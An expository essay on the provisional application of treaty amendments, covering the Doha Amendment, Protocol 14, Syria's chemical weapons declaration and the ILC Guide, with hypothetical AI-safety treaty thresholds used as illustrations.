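# Provisional application of treaty amendments before they enter into force

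## Why amendments wait, and what provisional application changes

A treaty amendment changes the text of a treaty already in operation. The states that belong to the treaty, its parties, usually negotiate the change together and adopt an agreed wording at a conference. Adoption alone rarely binds any of them. Each government normally has to give its final consent afterwards, often after a vote in parliament, and the amendment becomes binding only when enough governments have consented, which can take years.

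Under provisional application, states agree to apply an amendment, or part of one, as binding law before it has entered into force for them. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, defines it in its non-binding *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) as a voluntary mechanism for giving a treaty immediate effect while the national and international steps towards entry into force are still incomplete. Governments use it for whole treaties as well as amendments, sometimes for much longer than the name suggests. States applied the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally for nearly half a century, as Klabbers (2025) points out in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*.

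Any treaty on AI safety would have to deal with the same wait, while AI systems change within months.

### The path of one amendment

The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol went very slowly through all the normal stages of an amendment. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set binding emission limits for developed countries. Its first limits covered 2008 to 2012, so the parties needed an amendment to set new limits from 1 January 2013.

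An amendment begins as a proposal, and many treaties have their own procedure for this. Where a treaty has none, the default rules in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (United Nations, 1969) entitle every party to be notified of the proposal and to take part in the negotiations. A working group negotiated the new Kyoto limits. During the talks, the UN's climate secretariat circulated a draft that still left open whether the new period would end in 2017 or 2020 (UNFCCC, 2012).

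Adoption fixes an amendment's wording. The Kyoto parties adopted theirs in Doha on 8 December 2012, 24 days before the new period was to begin. In the same decision, printed in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), they set 31 December 2020 as the period's last day and called on all parties to accept the amendment as soon as possible. The text then went to the depositary, the state or organization that receives and circulates a treaty's formal papers. Kyoto's depositary, the UN Secretary-General, sent the amendment to all parties on 21 December 2012, according to the UNFCCC.

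The next step is formal acceptance, in which a state gives its final consent to be bound by sending the depositary a signed document. This may be called a ratification, acceptance or approval, but the legal effect is much the same. The number of these documents that the treaty requires is the acceptance threshold. Under the Kyoto Protocol the threshold is three quarters of the parties, which meant 144 acceptances. The amendment enters into force, becoming fully binding on the states that have accepted it, on the ninetieth day after the depositary receives the last acceptance needed.

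The United Arab Emirates was the first state to accept the Doha Amendment, in April 2013, and four more followed that year, according to the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2012). Almost five years after adoption, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Doha Amendment Reaches 95 Ratifications* put the count at 95. The European Union and eleven of its member states did not deposit their acceptances until 21 December 2017. Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reports that Nigeria supplied the 144th acceptance on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline. The same day, the Secretary-General gave notice in the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020) that the amendment would enter into force on 31 December 2020. That was the ninetieth day after Nigeria's acceptance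 and the last day of the period that the amendment regulated.

### What the delay cost

The amendment covered a period of 2,922 days but was in force on only one of them. If the negotiators had chosen 2017 as the end date, the period would have ended with the amendment still dozens of acceptances short of the number needed to enter into force.

The threshold partly explains the delay, because it made the timing depend largely on governments with little at stake. Only 37 states and the European Union took on emission limits for the second period, so at least 107 of the 144 acceptances had to come from states with no new limits. Climate Home News noted that most of the countries that had still not accepted the amendment in October 2020 were developing countries without such limits.

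The delay did not wreck the policy. The 37 countries had to cut their emissions to at least 18 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, and by 2018 they had already reached 25.3 per cent below. When the European Union accepted the amendment, it told the depositary that its laws for carrying out the commitment were already in force. The parties had also agreed on interim arrangements, including the option to apply the amendment provisionally. Climate Home News called the amendment's entry into force mostly symbolic.

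For eight years the amendment lacked full legal force, which had some practical consequences. Under the Doha decision, for example, a country could count carbon credits from projects in developing countries towards its new limit only once the amendment was in force for it. The delay also hurt confidence. Analysts told Climate Home News that failing to bring the amendment into force would have undermined trust in the climate negotiations, regardless of the effect on emissions.

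A similar delay would probably do more damage in a treaty on AI. The Doha limits were late but not obsolete, because a tonne of carbon dioxide was the same thing in 2020 as in 2012. Technical rules for AI can go out of date before they enter into force. A treaty might require safety tests for every model above a training-compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, so a threshold that covers all the dangerous models in one year may miss some a year or two later. The parties would then want to lower the threshold or add new tests. On the Doha timetable, an amendment adopted in December 2018, before OpenAI had released its early language model GPT-2, would enter into force at the end of 2026, when its safety requirements would probably no longer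 suit the systems in use.

### Who an amendment binds

Articles 39 and 40 of the Vienna Convention set out the general rules on amendment. Under Article 39, the parties may amend a treaty by agreement, and that agreement follows the same rules on conclusion and entry into force as a new treaty, unless the treaty being amended provides otherwise. Each state therefore has to consent to the amendment. If the states have not settled how it enters into force, Article 24 requires the consent of all the states that negotiated it. Negotiators therefore write in lower thresholds, such as Kyoto's three quarters.

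A threshold determines when an amendment enters into force, but does not by itself bind the minority. Under Article 40, paragraph 4, an amending agreement does not bind a party to the original treaty that has not joined the amending agreement. Klabbers remarks that Article 40 contains little else of substance and mainly concerns the position of states unwilling to accept a change. Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", so parties can depart from the rule, but only in the treaty itself.

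One treaty can therefore split into two versions. For example, an AI treaty might set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If states A and B accept an amendment that lowers the threshold to 10^25, and state C does not, A and B owe each other the stricter rule once the amendment is in force. The old threshold still applies between C and each of them, because under Article 30, paragraph 4(b), the treaty that both states have joined governs their obligations to each other. If state D joins later without addressing the point, it becomes a party to the amended treaty and, in its dealings with C, to the unamended one.

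The Kyoto Protocol contains the same principle, and the Doha Amendment entered into force only for the parties that had accepted it. The amendment's table set emission limits for Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, but none of the three appears in the United Nations list of acceptances. Their limits therefore did not bind them on the one day of the commitment period when the amendment was in force.

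Provisional application does not change this principle. In the example, A and B could agree to apply the 10^25 threshold to each other from the day of adoption, without waiting for parliamentary approval. C would have no new obligations. The International Law Commission states explicitly that provisional application does not affect the rights and obligations of other states. It therefore lets states that want an amendment apply it sooner, but does not bind a state that opposes it, which may be the state whose companies build the most capable systems.

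### Article 25

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention sets out the basic rule on provisional application. States apply all or part of a treaty provisionally until it enters into force if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states have agreed to it in some other way. Unless the states have arranged otherwise, a state ends provisional application for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party. Article 39 extends the part of the Convention that contains Article 25 to amendments, so the same rules apply to amendments as to new treaties.

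Klabbers thinks it would be a stretch to say that Article 25 regulates provisional application at all, since the text leaves open how far provisional application binds and what part national law plays in it. The 2021 Guide fills some of these gaps, such as what forms an agreement to apply a treaty provisionally can take. Other gaps go back to the drafting, and to one change of wording in particular.

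### From "entry into force" to "application"

While the International Law Commission was drafting the Vienna Convention, from 1950 to 1966, its members wrote throughout about treaties that "enter into force provisionally". The UN Secretariat's *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention* (2013) traces what happened to the phrase. It described something governments already did, especially in trade and customs agreements. Humphrey Waldock, who steered the later drafts, said they typically did so because the matter was urgent or because the treaty was so plainly desirable that parliamentary approval was almost certain. An update to AI safety requirements could easily be urgent, but whether its approval was almost certain would depend on the parliament.

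In 1965 Paul Reuter, a member of the Commission, objected that the phrase was "quite incorrect". He argued that entry into force brings the whole treaty into effect, including the final clauses on matters such as joining and leaving. Governments in a hurry wanted only to start applying the substantive rules at once. Roberto Ago, another member, thought that the Commission was mixing up two situations. In one, the treaty is in force from signature and lapses if ratification never comes. In the other, the treaty is not yet in force, but the states have a second, smaller agreement in force to apply some or all of its clauses in the meantime.

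Waldock saw little practical difference between provisional entry into force and provisional application, and the Commission kept the first term, partly because treaties themselves commonly used it. At the 1968 Vienna conference, where governments met to turn the draft into a convention, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia proposed "provisional application" instead. Czechoslovakia's delegate said that a treaty could hardly enter into force twice. The French delegate found provisional entry into force hard to define in law, and Italy's wanted to keep application, a matter of practice, separate from entry into force, a formal legal notion. Iraq disagreed because it considered the legal position the same under either name. Waldock also defended the Commission's text, arguing that a state can have a duty to apply a clause only if some instrument, either the treaty or a side agreement, is already in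 force. The new wording passed by 72 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

Waldock's point came up again the following year. The Convention requires states to perform every treaty in force in good faith, and delegates disagreed about whether this rule still covered a provisionally applied treaty if it was no longer described as "in force". India's delegate thought it did not, and that only a general duty of good faith applied. The British and Norwegian delegates thought the rule plainly applied. Yugoslavia wanted a separate article declaring provisionally applied treaties binding. The drafting committee left that article out as self-evident, and the conference adopted what became Article 25 by 87 votes to 1, with 13 abstentions. The committee's view has held up, and the Commission now states the binding effect outright in its Guide, but saying so in the Convention in 1969 would have prevented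 a good deal of later argument.

The paragraph on ending provisional application also came from governments. Under the Commission's 1962 draft, provisional application lasted until the treaty entered into force or the states concerned agreed to stop. The Dutch government pointed out that this would keep a state bound even after its parliament had rejected the treaty. In response, the Commission deleted the passage on termination in 1965. At the Vienna conference, Belgium, Hungary and Poland proposed a way for states to withdraw, and the delegates approved the idea by 69 votes to 1, with 20 abstentions. But Guatemala, Costa Rica, Cameroon and Uruguay said they could not support the article because it conflicted with their constitutions. Waldock was surprised by the anxiety, since nothing in the article obliges a state to use the procedure.

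Under the changed wording, a state that applies an amendment provisionally has not accepted it. The state follows the amendment's rules early, but it does not count towards the acceptance threshold, and its parliament can still decide whether to approve the amendment. The International Law Commission maintains this distinction and warns that the term "provisional entry into force", which survives in many treaties, has caused confusion about what states have agreed to. It also insists that provisional application is not a substitute for bringing a treaty into force or a way to avoid national procedures.

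### Tacit acceptance, the duty after signature, and pledges

Three other arrangements also do some work before, or instead of, formal acceptance by each state.

Under tacit acceptance, an amendment enters into force on a set date unless enough states object. This removes the wait, whereas provisional application lets states apply the amendment during it. The parties have to write tacit acceptance into the treaty beforehand, as Article 40 allows, but under Article 25 they can agree on provisional application after a problem has appeared.

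Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification, or has already consented to be bound, to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force. Such a state must not sabotage a new testing requirement, but it does not have to carry out the tests, which provisional application would require. The duty may not arise when an amendment is adopted, because amendments such as Doha's go from the conference to formal acceptance without being signed.

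A political pledge is a public promise to follow the new rules without a legal obligation. The Dutch government observed in 1965 that states could also bring a treaty into operation early on this non-binding basis, and many governments would find that easier domestically. A state that breaks such a pledge may lose credibility but does not violate international law, whereas breaking a provisionally applied rule is a violation for which the other states applying that rule can hold it responsible.

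## How states agree to apply an amendment provisionally

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states agree on provisional application in the treaty itself or "in some other manner", a phrase the article does not explain. The ILC Guide supplies much of the missing detail. Guideline 3 restates the general rule, Guideline 4 lists the forms the agreement can take, and Guideline 5 covers when provisional application begins.

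### How much weight the Guide carries

The International Law Commission took up the subject in May 2012 and appointed one of its members, the Mexican diplomat Juan Manuel Gómez-Robledo, as special rapporteur, who prepares drafts for the others to debate. The Commission's *Provisional application of treaties* lists six reports, a first full version in 2018, comments from governments, and the adoption of the final text, a Guide, on 26 July 2021. Gómez-Robledo recalls in *The Provisional Application of Treaties* (2018) that early on, some governments and members of the Commission feared the Commission would seem to be promoting a way around constitutional requirements. Governments were still cautious when they received the finished Guide. In the UN General Assembly's resolution *Provisional application of treaties* (2021), they stressed that provisional application is voluntary and optional,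 and they took note of the Guide without endorsing its contents.

The International Law Commission presents the Guide as mainly a description of existing law, with some parts closer to recommendations. The United States asked the Commission to indicate which guidelines had enough state practice behind them to count as customary law. *Provisional Application of Treaties* (Mik, 2022) reports the American view that a guideline without significant practice reflects only the Commission's ideas about how the law should develop. A government that relies on the Guide should therefore be ready to show what states have done.

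### The 2017 survey of treaties

The fullest account of that practice is the UN Secretariat's *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2017), a survey the Commission requested. The Secretariat searched the UN's treaty collection for "provisional application" and "provisional entry into force", and analysed over 400 bilateral and over 40 multilateral treaties, nearly all concluded since 1996. Most of the bilateral treaties contained their own clause on provisional application, and few relied on a separate agreement. Separate agreements were more common for multilateral treaties, which the Secretariat attributes partly to their demanding conditions for entry into force. These agreements also tended to give reasons, such as unexpected difficulty in obtaining ratifications. An amendment that has too few acceptances to enter into force is in much the same position.

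The sample is incomplete because governments do not register every treaty, and they often register a provisionally applied one only after it has entered into force. It also leaves out many multilateral treaties whose depositary is not the UN Secretary-General. The Secretariat concludes that the true numbers are higher. The sample probably also over-represents successes, because states may never have registered treaties that they applied for a while and then abandoned. *Fifth report on the provisional application of treaties* (Gómez-Robledo, 2018) considers the sample representative, though not exhaustive. It may be representative of treaties in general, but only a handful of the multilateral examples are amendments.

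### A clause in the amendment

Negotiators who expect a delay can write provisional application into the amendment. The countries that share the Sava river did so in 2004, when they amended their framework agreement and stated that the changes "shall be provisionally applied". Negotiators can also limit provisional application to the urgent parts. In 1996 the parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limits tanks and other heavy weapons, agreed on a further document and listed the sections that would apply at once.

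Such a clause is open to Waldock's 1968 objection, because it belongs to a text that is not yet in force. Article 24, paragraph 4, of the Vienna Convention solves a similar problem for some final provisions, such as those on the depositary's functions, which apply from adoption. Mik points out that the paragraph does not mention provisional application, although it ends with a general reference to matters that necessarily arise before entry into force. Mik argues that the legal basis for provisional application is always a side agreement, and that the clause only shows what the states intended. If this is right, the clause does not bind a state unless the state also agreed through some act, such as a signature or a declaration.

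States can also provide for provisional application of amendments in the original treaty. The 1980 air services agreement between the Netherlands and Qatar provides that any agreed change takes effect provisionally at once, while each side completes its constitutional formalities. The two governments later used this clause for an amendment. Such a clause needs precise wording. An agreement between Uganda and the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights provides that amendments enter into force under the same conditions as the agreement itself, and those conditions include a period of provisional application. The UN Secretariat could not tell whether provisional application therefore extended to amendments.

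The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, lets the court's judges make provisional rules of procedure in urgent cases by a two-thirds majority. These rules apply until the member states adopt, amend or reject them at their next session. The judges first used this power in February 2016. The member states discussed the new rule at their session that November but kept it under study without deciding. Kenya then argued that the court should stop applying the rule in the meantime, while Belgium considered that a matter for the court alone. A clause of this kind should specify what happens if the states fail to decide.

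### A separate treaty: Protocol 14

If the amendment has no such clause, states can conclude a second treaty to apply it provisionally. Guideline 4 sets few requirements for the second treaty's form, so an exchange of letters or a memorandum of understanding can be enough if the states intend it to bind them. Some states do this almost immediately. Caribbean states adopted an agreement establishing a regional climate change centre on 4 February 2002 and concluded a protocol on its provisional application the next day. Others do so only after ratification has stalled, as European states did with Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights.

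Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted in May 2004, was meant to help the European Court of Human Rights deal with its caseload. Among other changes, it let a single judge reject plainly inadmissible applications and let committees of three judges decide cases covered by settled case law. It could enter into force only after every party to the Convention had accepted it. By early 2009 only Russia had not ratified it, so the court could not use the new procedures for any country.

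On 12 May 2009 the member states of the Council of Europe, the organization behind the Convention, adopted the Madrid Agreement. It covered only the provisions on single judges and committees, which were to apply together. A state opted in by notifying the Council's Secretary General. From the first day of the following month, the new procedures applied to applications against that state, including those already pending. In a case against two or more states, the court could use the new procedures only if all of them had agreed. Ten states made declarations, including Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. The Netherlands said in its declaration that the arrangement fully satisfied Article 25, since the states had agreed on provisional application "in some other manner".

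Fifteen days later the same governments adopted a second instrument, Protocol 14 *bis*, with similar procedural changes. It needed only three acceptances to enter into force and had its own clause on provisional application, which seven states used. Both arrangements ended when Protocol 14 itself entered into force on 1 June 2010.

The Madrid Agreement is a good precedent for amendments, but not every amendment will be as easy to apply to some states and not others. The court could easily use one procedure for cases against Germany and another for cases against Russia. States can also apply a safety-testing rule this way if each of them regulates the developers on its own territory. An amendment that changed how a common inspectorate makes decisions would be much harder to apply to only some states.

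### A resolution of the meeting of the parties

A separate treaty takes time to negotiate and may need domestic approval. Guideline 4 therefore also lets states agree to provisional application through a resolution or decision of an international organization or intergovernmental conference. The International Law Commission reads "conference" broadly enough to include a meeting of the parties. The resolution has to follow the body's own rules and reflect the agreement of the states concerned.

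The World Tourism Organization has used this route twice. Its assembly adopted an amendment to the organization's statutes in 1983, but by 1997 the amendment still lacked the required approval of two thirds of the members. The assembly noted this "with regret" and decided to apply the amendment provisionally. In 2001 it changed a financing rule and decided in the same resolution that the new text would apply immediately. The statutes' article on amendments does not mention provisional application, and the assembly evidently did not take that as a prohibition. However, both changes concerned the organization's internal affairs. Members might have examined the legal basis more closely if the resolutions had required them to regulate private companies.

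More recently, the parties to the London Protocol on dumping at sea adopted a resolution under which only states that file a declaration apply an amendment provisionally. The Energy Charter Conference adopted a decision that provides for provisional application by every party that does not opt out.

### A declaration by one state

The last form in Guideline 4 is a declaration by a single state that the others accept. The International Law Commission calls this an exceptional possibility, for when the treaty is silent and the states have made no other arrangement. The others must accept the declaration expressly, preferably in writing, and not objecting is insufficient. The Commission's one example, Syria's declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention, does not seem to meet this requirement.

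Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, amid high international tension and as part of a deal involving the major powers. The Convention was due to enter into force for Syria 30 days later, but Gómez-Robledo writes that even this short wait was politically unacceptable. Syria therefore told the UN Secretary-General, the depositary, that it would apply the Convention provisionally in the meantime. The Convention has no clause on provisional application, and its negotiators had not discussed the possibility. The head of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the Convention, treated the declaration as a "request" and had the depositary forward it to the other parties, none of which objected. The organization's Executive Council then relied on the declaration when it adopted a plan for destroying Syria's chemical weapons.

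In 2018 Gómez-Robledo treated the parties' silence as agreement, because the Secretary-General had circulated Syria's declaration and nobody had commented. Governments were meanwhile asking the Commission to clarify what an "accepted" declaration was, as Gómez-Robledo noted in the fifth report. In its 2021 commentary the Commission answered that acceptance must be express, but it kept Syria as the illustration.

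The Executive Council acted on Syria's declaration, but its action can hardly count as the acceptance the Guide requires. Each state that is to apply the treaty in its relations with the declaring state must accept the declaration, and only a minority of the parties sit on the Council. A better explanation is that the declaration satisfied Article 25 but not the Guide. Article 25 prescribes no form, and Mik thinks it allows even a tacit agreement, although he insists that acceptance of a declaration cannot be presumed without evidence. The parties' silence was fairly good evidence in Syria's case, because the declaration was public, the parties were following events closely, and nearly all the new duties fell on Syria.

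The Guide's stricter rule makes more sense where a declaration would also place duties on other states. Suppose one party to an AI treaty declares that it will apply a new testing requirement at once and expects the others to do the same. Some may fail to reply because nobody in the ministry has read the notice. Their silence should not bind them, and the declaring state would need written acceptances before it could hold any other state to the requirement.

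### Whether an amendment is a "treaty"

Article 25 covers the provisional application of "a treaty or a part of a treaty" and does not mention amendments. The Guide has no separate guideline on them. But the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as any written agreement between states under international law, whatever its name, so an amending protocol such as Protocol 14 plainly qualifies.

Article 25 can also be read to cover an amendment that a conference adopts and sends out for acceptance without any signatures, though this case is less obvious. Such an amendment is arguably only a proposed text until states accept it, but so is a new treaty that nobody has ratified, and Article 25 exists for that situation. Article 39, which extends the same rules to amendments, supports this reading, and so does practice. The UN's treaty register lists both of the World Tourism Organization's amendments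 as provisionally applied, and the UN Secretariat discusses amendments alongside treaties without suggesting that they need a different legal basis.

The Guide's commentary rules out using provisional application to modify a treaty's content. In context, this appears to concern the text that states are applying provisionally, which they cannot rewrite merely by applying it early. It does not seem to rule out provisionally applying an amendment, which leaves the original treaty's wording unchanged. Mik mentions a bolder view, from a commentator on Article 25, that states can use provisional application to change an earlier treaty without going through the amendment procedure. That view is hard to reconcile with the Commission's position that provisional application should not replace entry into force.

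Article 25 therefore covers amendments that need formal acceptance, unless the original treaty provides otherwise. It fits less well where a treaty lets a committee or a meeting of the parties update a technical annex by binding decision. The treaty's institutions make such a decision, and any power to apply it provisionally would have to come from the treaty, as it does for the judges under the Rome Statute. Mik would also allow provisional application of binding resolutions, but acknowledges that this goes beyond the law of treaties.

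### States that joined later

Where the treaty has no clause on provisional application, Article 25 requires the agreement of "the negotiating States", meaning those that took part in drawing up and adopting the text. This causes problems when an amendment is still not in force years after it was adopted. For example, an assembly that votes in 1997 on a text from 1983 will usually include members that had no part in writing it, and a literal reading of Article 25 gives them no role.

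The UN Secretariat's survey found no clear answer. Its best evidence came from the 1994 International Tropical Timber Agreement, which never fully entered into force. The agreement's council extended it in 2000 and 2002, and the extensions covered states that had joined after the negotiations, such as Mexico, Nigeria and Poland. The other example was Montenegro, which became independent in 2006, two years after Protocol 14 was adopted. It could still have opted in under the Madrid Agreement but never did, so the example shows only that other states were willing to include a newcomer.

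The Commission nevertheless left "negotiating" out of Guideline 3 and referred instead to "the States or international organizations concerned". In its 2021 debate, the South African member, Dire Tladi, saw no need to restore the word (International Law Commission, *Provisional summary record of the 3517th meeting*, 2021). He agreed with the United Kingdom that a state outside the negotiations could apply a treaty provisionally if the treaty allowed it and the state chose to. Little practice supports the change, but the reasoning is sound, because a state that did not negotiate a treaty harms nobody by choosing to take on an obligation under it.

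The change may matter even more for states that negotiated the amendment and now oppose it. If Article 25 requires all the negotiating states to agree, one opponent could stop the others from applying the amendment among themselves. The Commission describes the states concerned as those that take on rights and obligations through provisional application. On that reading, only the states that will apply the amendment have to agree, and an opponent can stay out but cannot block the others. A meeting of the parties could reduce the uncertainty by stating in its resolution that any party, whenever it joined, may apply the amendment provisionally with the others that do so.

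### States that voted against

Many treaties let the meeting of the parties adopt decisions by majority vote. If 80 of 100 parties vote to apply a lower training-compute threshold immediately, the resolution may be valid under the meeting's rules, but that does not necessarily oblige the other 20 to apply it.

The Commission's 2018 draft listed a conference resolution as a form of agreement without mentioning the consent of each state, which left it unclear whether that consent was required. The United States objected strongly, arguing that a resolution creates obligations only for states that consented to it, whatever procedure the conference used. Mik notes that a resolution is formally the act of an organization, which is legally separate from its members, so the resolution alone does not show that each of them agreed.

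To meet the objections, Gómez-Robledo proposed adding that a resolution counts if the state concerned has not opposed it. That would have protected states that voted against the resolution, but not those that were absent or silent. In the 2021 debate, August Reinisch, the Austrian member, pointed out that under this wording a declaration would need acceptance while a resolution would need only a lack of opposition. He wanted both to require acceptance. Tladi added that no form of provisional application should bind a state without its consent. The Commission dropped the phrase and wrote that a resolution must reflect the agreement of the states concerned.

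Under the final text, a state that votes against the resolution has not agreed to provisional application, so the 20 states in the example are free to keep the old threshold. Some doubt remains because a resolution must follow the rules of the organization or conference, and the International Law Commission explains that these rules determine how states express their agreement. An ordinary rule allowing majority decisions governs when the meeting has adopted a decision, and it goes too far to read such a rule as making the majority's agreement everyone's agreement. It would be different if the treaty expressly gave the meeting power to impose provisional application on all parties by majority, because each state would have consented to that power when it joined the treaty.

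It is harder to tell which states have agreed when a decision is made by consensus, because no state votes and a delegation may say nothing. If the meeting's rules treat the absence of a formal objection as agreement, a delegation in the room has probably agreed. The case for treating a state that sent nobody as having agreed is much weaker. A careful resolution would therefore list the states that have agreed, or ask each of them for written notice.

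### Opting in, opting out and the starting date

Opt-in and opt-out arrangements both require consent, but states give it differently. Under an opt-in, a state consents by making a declaration, so the depositary has a dated document from each participant, and nothing changes for a state that makes no declaration. Under an opt-out, the state must have consented by some earlier act, such as voting for the text or signing it, and it then has a period in which to refuse. The 1994 seabed agreement, for example, applied provisionally to states that had consented to its adoption unless they notified the depositary otherwise.

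An opt-out is doubtful when a state has not first taken some act of its own, such as signing. Tladi raised this problem about a draft model clause under which provisional application could begin on a fixed date without a signature. He said that nearly 200 states were then negotiating a treaty on marine life in the high seas and that, to his knowledge, Eswatini had never made a statement in the talks. He thought it would be "rather strange" to treat such a state as having accepted provisional application because it did nothing. Turkey objected to opt-outs more generally. In comments that Mik quotes, it asked that states be able to choose provisional application by declaration, instead of having to file a refusal to avoid it.

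An opt-in is legally clear, but it can reduce participation. The 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks that cross maritime boundaries let any state choose to apply it provisionally by giving written notice, but none of the states that were parties by 2017 had done so before the agreement entered into force in 2001. An opt-out has the opposite effect, because a busy or undecided government stays in unless it acts.

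Guideline 5 lets the states choose the starting date. They usually choose the date of signature, a fixed date, the date of a state's notice, or the date a resolution is adopted. The date of signature is often unavailable for amendments. As Mik points out, the Guide provides no default if the states choose no date, so the agreement needs to set one.

Treaties also differ in when they let a state opt in. The treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions allow a state to declare provisional application only when it ratifies or otherwise formally accepts them. A state can therefore apply them provisionally between its own acceptance and their entry into force, but not while its government is still waiting for parliament's approval. The 2013 Arms Trade Treaty also allows a declaration at signature, but the UN Secretariat found that only Spain and Serbia had made theirs then. Almost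 every other state that used the option waited until it was ready to ratify.

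## What provisional application binds states to, and how it ends

An agreement to apply an amendment provisionally may be only a sentence or two long and leave out most of what the states could later dispute. Guidelines 6 to 9 of the ILC Guide supply default rules on legal effect, reservations, breach and termination. States can agree on different rules, and they have good reason to do so for termination.

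### A binding duty unless the states agree otherwise

Under Guideline 6, provisional application creates a legally binding obligation to apply the treaty, or the chosen part of it, except to the extent that the states have agreed otherwise. The International Law Commission notes that agreements on provisional application often do not mention legal effect, in which case they are presumed binding. If a resolution provides that the parties "shall provisionally apply" a lower training-compute threshold, it binds the states that agreed to it, even without a sentence on legal effect. Parties that want only a political pledge have to make that clear.

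Governments treat provisional application as different from a non-binding arrangement. In the International Law Commission's *Provisional summary record of the 3518th meeting* (2021), Michael Wood, the Commission's British member, said that after leaving the European Union, Britain applied some of its replacement trade agreements provisionally. Where constitutional rules made that impossible, it mostly relied on non-binding memorandums of understanding with the other country.

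Guideline 6 also requires states to perform a provisionally applied treaty in good faith, the same standard that Article 26 of the Vienna Convention sets for treaties in force. Some delegates in 1969 had doubted that Article 26 covered provisionally applied treaties, but Wood pointed out that the Commission's 1966 commentary had already extended it to them. Good faith requires more than formal compliance, so a government that adopted a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but let its developers split a training run into smaller ones to stay below it would probably violate this duty.

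Under Guideline 8, a state that breaks a provisionally applied rule incurs international responsibility. The general law of state responsibility then requires it to stop the breach and make reparation for the injury. Gómez-Robledo (2016), in *Fourth report on the provisional application of treaties*, found that the delegations that discussed the topic in the UN General Assembly's legal committee in 2015 appeared to agree on this point.

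An injured state may still have trouble finding a court with power to hear its claim. Mathias Forteau, the French member, warned that a court's jurisdiction could depend on whether the duty comes from the provisionally applied treaty or from another source, such as the agreement to apply it. The parties can reduce that risk by also provisionally applying the treaty's clause on settling disputes.

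### Where the effect falls short of entry into force

The International Law Commission maintains that provisional application does not produce all the rights and obligations that follow from a state's final consent, and that some rules of treaty law do not apply to it. Its commentary does not list those rules, but several differences are clear enough.

The most important difference between provisional application and entry into force is how a state leaves. A state that applies an amendment provisionally can normally leave by giving notice, but once the amendment is in force for it, it must follow the treaty's withdrawal rules or, if there are none, the restrictive default rules of the Vienna Convention. Its duty under provisional application may also be narrower, because states can choose to apply only some provisions, or to apply them only as far as national law permits. Applying an amendment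 provisionally does not count towards the acceptance threshold.

While provisional application lasts, a rule binds a state as fully as it would if the amendment were in force. For example, a state that has agreed to apply a testing requirement provisionally must still carry out all the required tests.

Even limited agreement on the legal effects of provisional application took a long time to reach. Gómez-Robledo (2013), in *First report on the provisional application of treaties*, recalls that the Netherlands, commenting on the Commission's draft in the 1960s, thought provisional application would be a non-binding agreement that states were free to suspend. Israel's delegate at the Vienna conference took nearly the opposite view, that "provisionally" referred to time and not to legal effects. The scholars Gómez-Robledo cites are closer to Israel's view. René Lefeber defines provisional application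 as including "binding adherence" to a treaty's terms, and Denise Mathy considers that an agreement to apply a treaty provisionally has effects in international law like any other engagement between states.

By 2016 Gómez-Robledo had concluded that provisional application produces legal effects as if the treaty were actually in force. The International Law Commission's 2018 draft used similar wording, "as if the treaty were in force", and a number of governments objected to it. In the Commission's 2021 debate, the Korean member, Ki Gab Park, agreed that the phrase could be abused at the expense of national procedures. Dire Tladi argued that provisionally applied provisions bind states only to the extent they have agreed, which may be less than if the treaty were in force. Marja Lehto, the Finnish member, thought the phrase misleading where states apply only part of a treaty. Wood was willing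 to drop it, provided the commentary made clear that the agreement still bound the states.

The Commission deleted the phrase. Forteau thought that the remaining words, "a legally binding obligation to apply the treaty", were also flawed, because many treaties contain provisions that only recommend something, and an obligation to apply the whole treaty might seem to turn those recommendations into duties. He also complained that the draft did not clearly distinguish the provisionally applied treaty from the states' agreement to apply it provisionally, which enters fully into force at once.

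The worry about recommendations seems exaggerated, since a state can apply a recommendation by treating it as one. But Forteau's distinction between the two agreements is useful because it explains how a text that is not in force can be binding. Waldock gave essentially the same answer in 1968. The distinction also narrows the remaining disagreement. The members who wanted to delete the phrase still accepted that provisional application is binding, and differed mainly over how much of the rest of treaty law also applies.

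### Reservations

A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or modifies the legal effect of certain treaty provisions for itself. For example, a state might agree to apply new safety tests at once, except to models built for its armed forces. Guideline 7 leaves open whether a state can make such a reservation when it agrees to provisional application.

Gómez-Robledo saw nothing in principle to prevent a state from making a reservation during provisional application, since provisional application has legal effects and the purpose of a reservation is to exclude or modify such effects. However, he found no treaty that provided for reservations at this stage and no state that had made one. He suggested that states find it simpler to leave the troublesome provisions out of provisional application.

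The 2018 draft recognized this freedom in a guideline that led to one of the sharper disputes over the Guide. Patrícia Galvão Teles, the Portuguese member, said in the International Law Commission's debate that Brazil, China, the Czech Republic, Greece, Poland and the United States opposed the guideline. The United States called it "speculative thoughts on essentially academic questions". Galvão Teles and Gómez-Robledo counted most of the states that had commented as supporters. The Algerian member, Ahmed Laraba, disagreed with Gómez-Robledo's count because he thought all the states that had not asked for deletion wanted a more thorough analysis.

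Concepción Escobar Hernández, the Spanish member, made the best argument for allowing reservations. She thought it would be strange for a state to accept heavier duties during provisional application than after entry into force, when its reservation would apply. Lehto added that provisional application can last a long time. The European Union took five years to ratify its free trade agreement with South Korea, although provisional application had begun six months after signature. Lehto also thought that other states would learn more from a precise reservation than from the exclusion of a whole part of the treaty.

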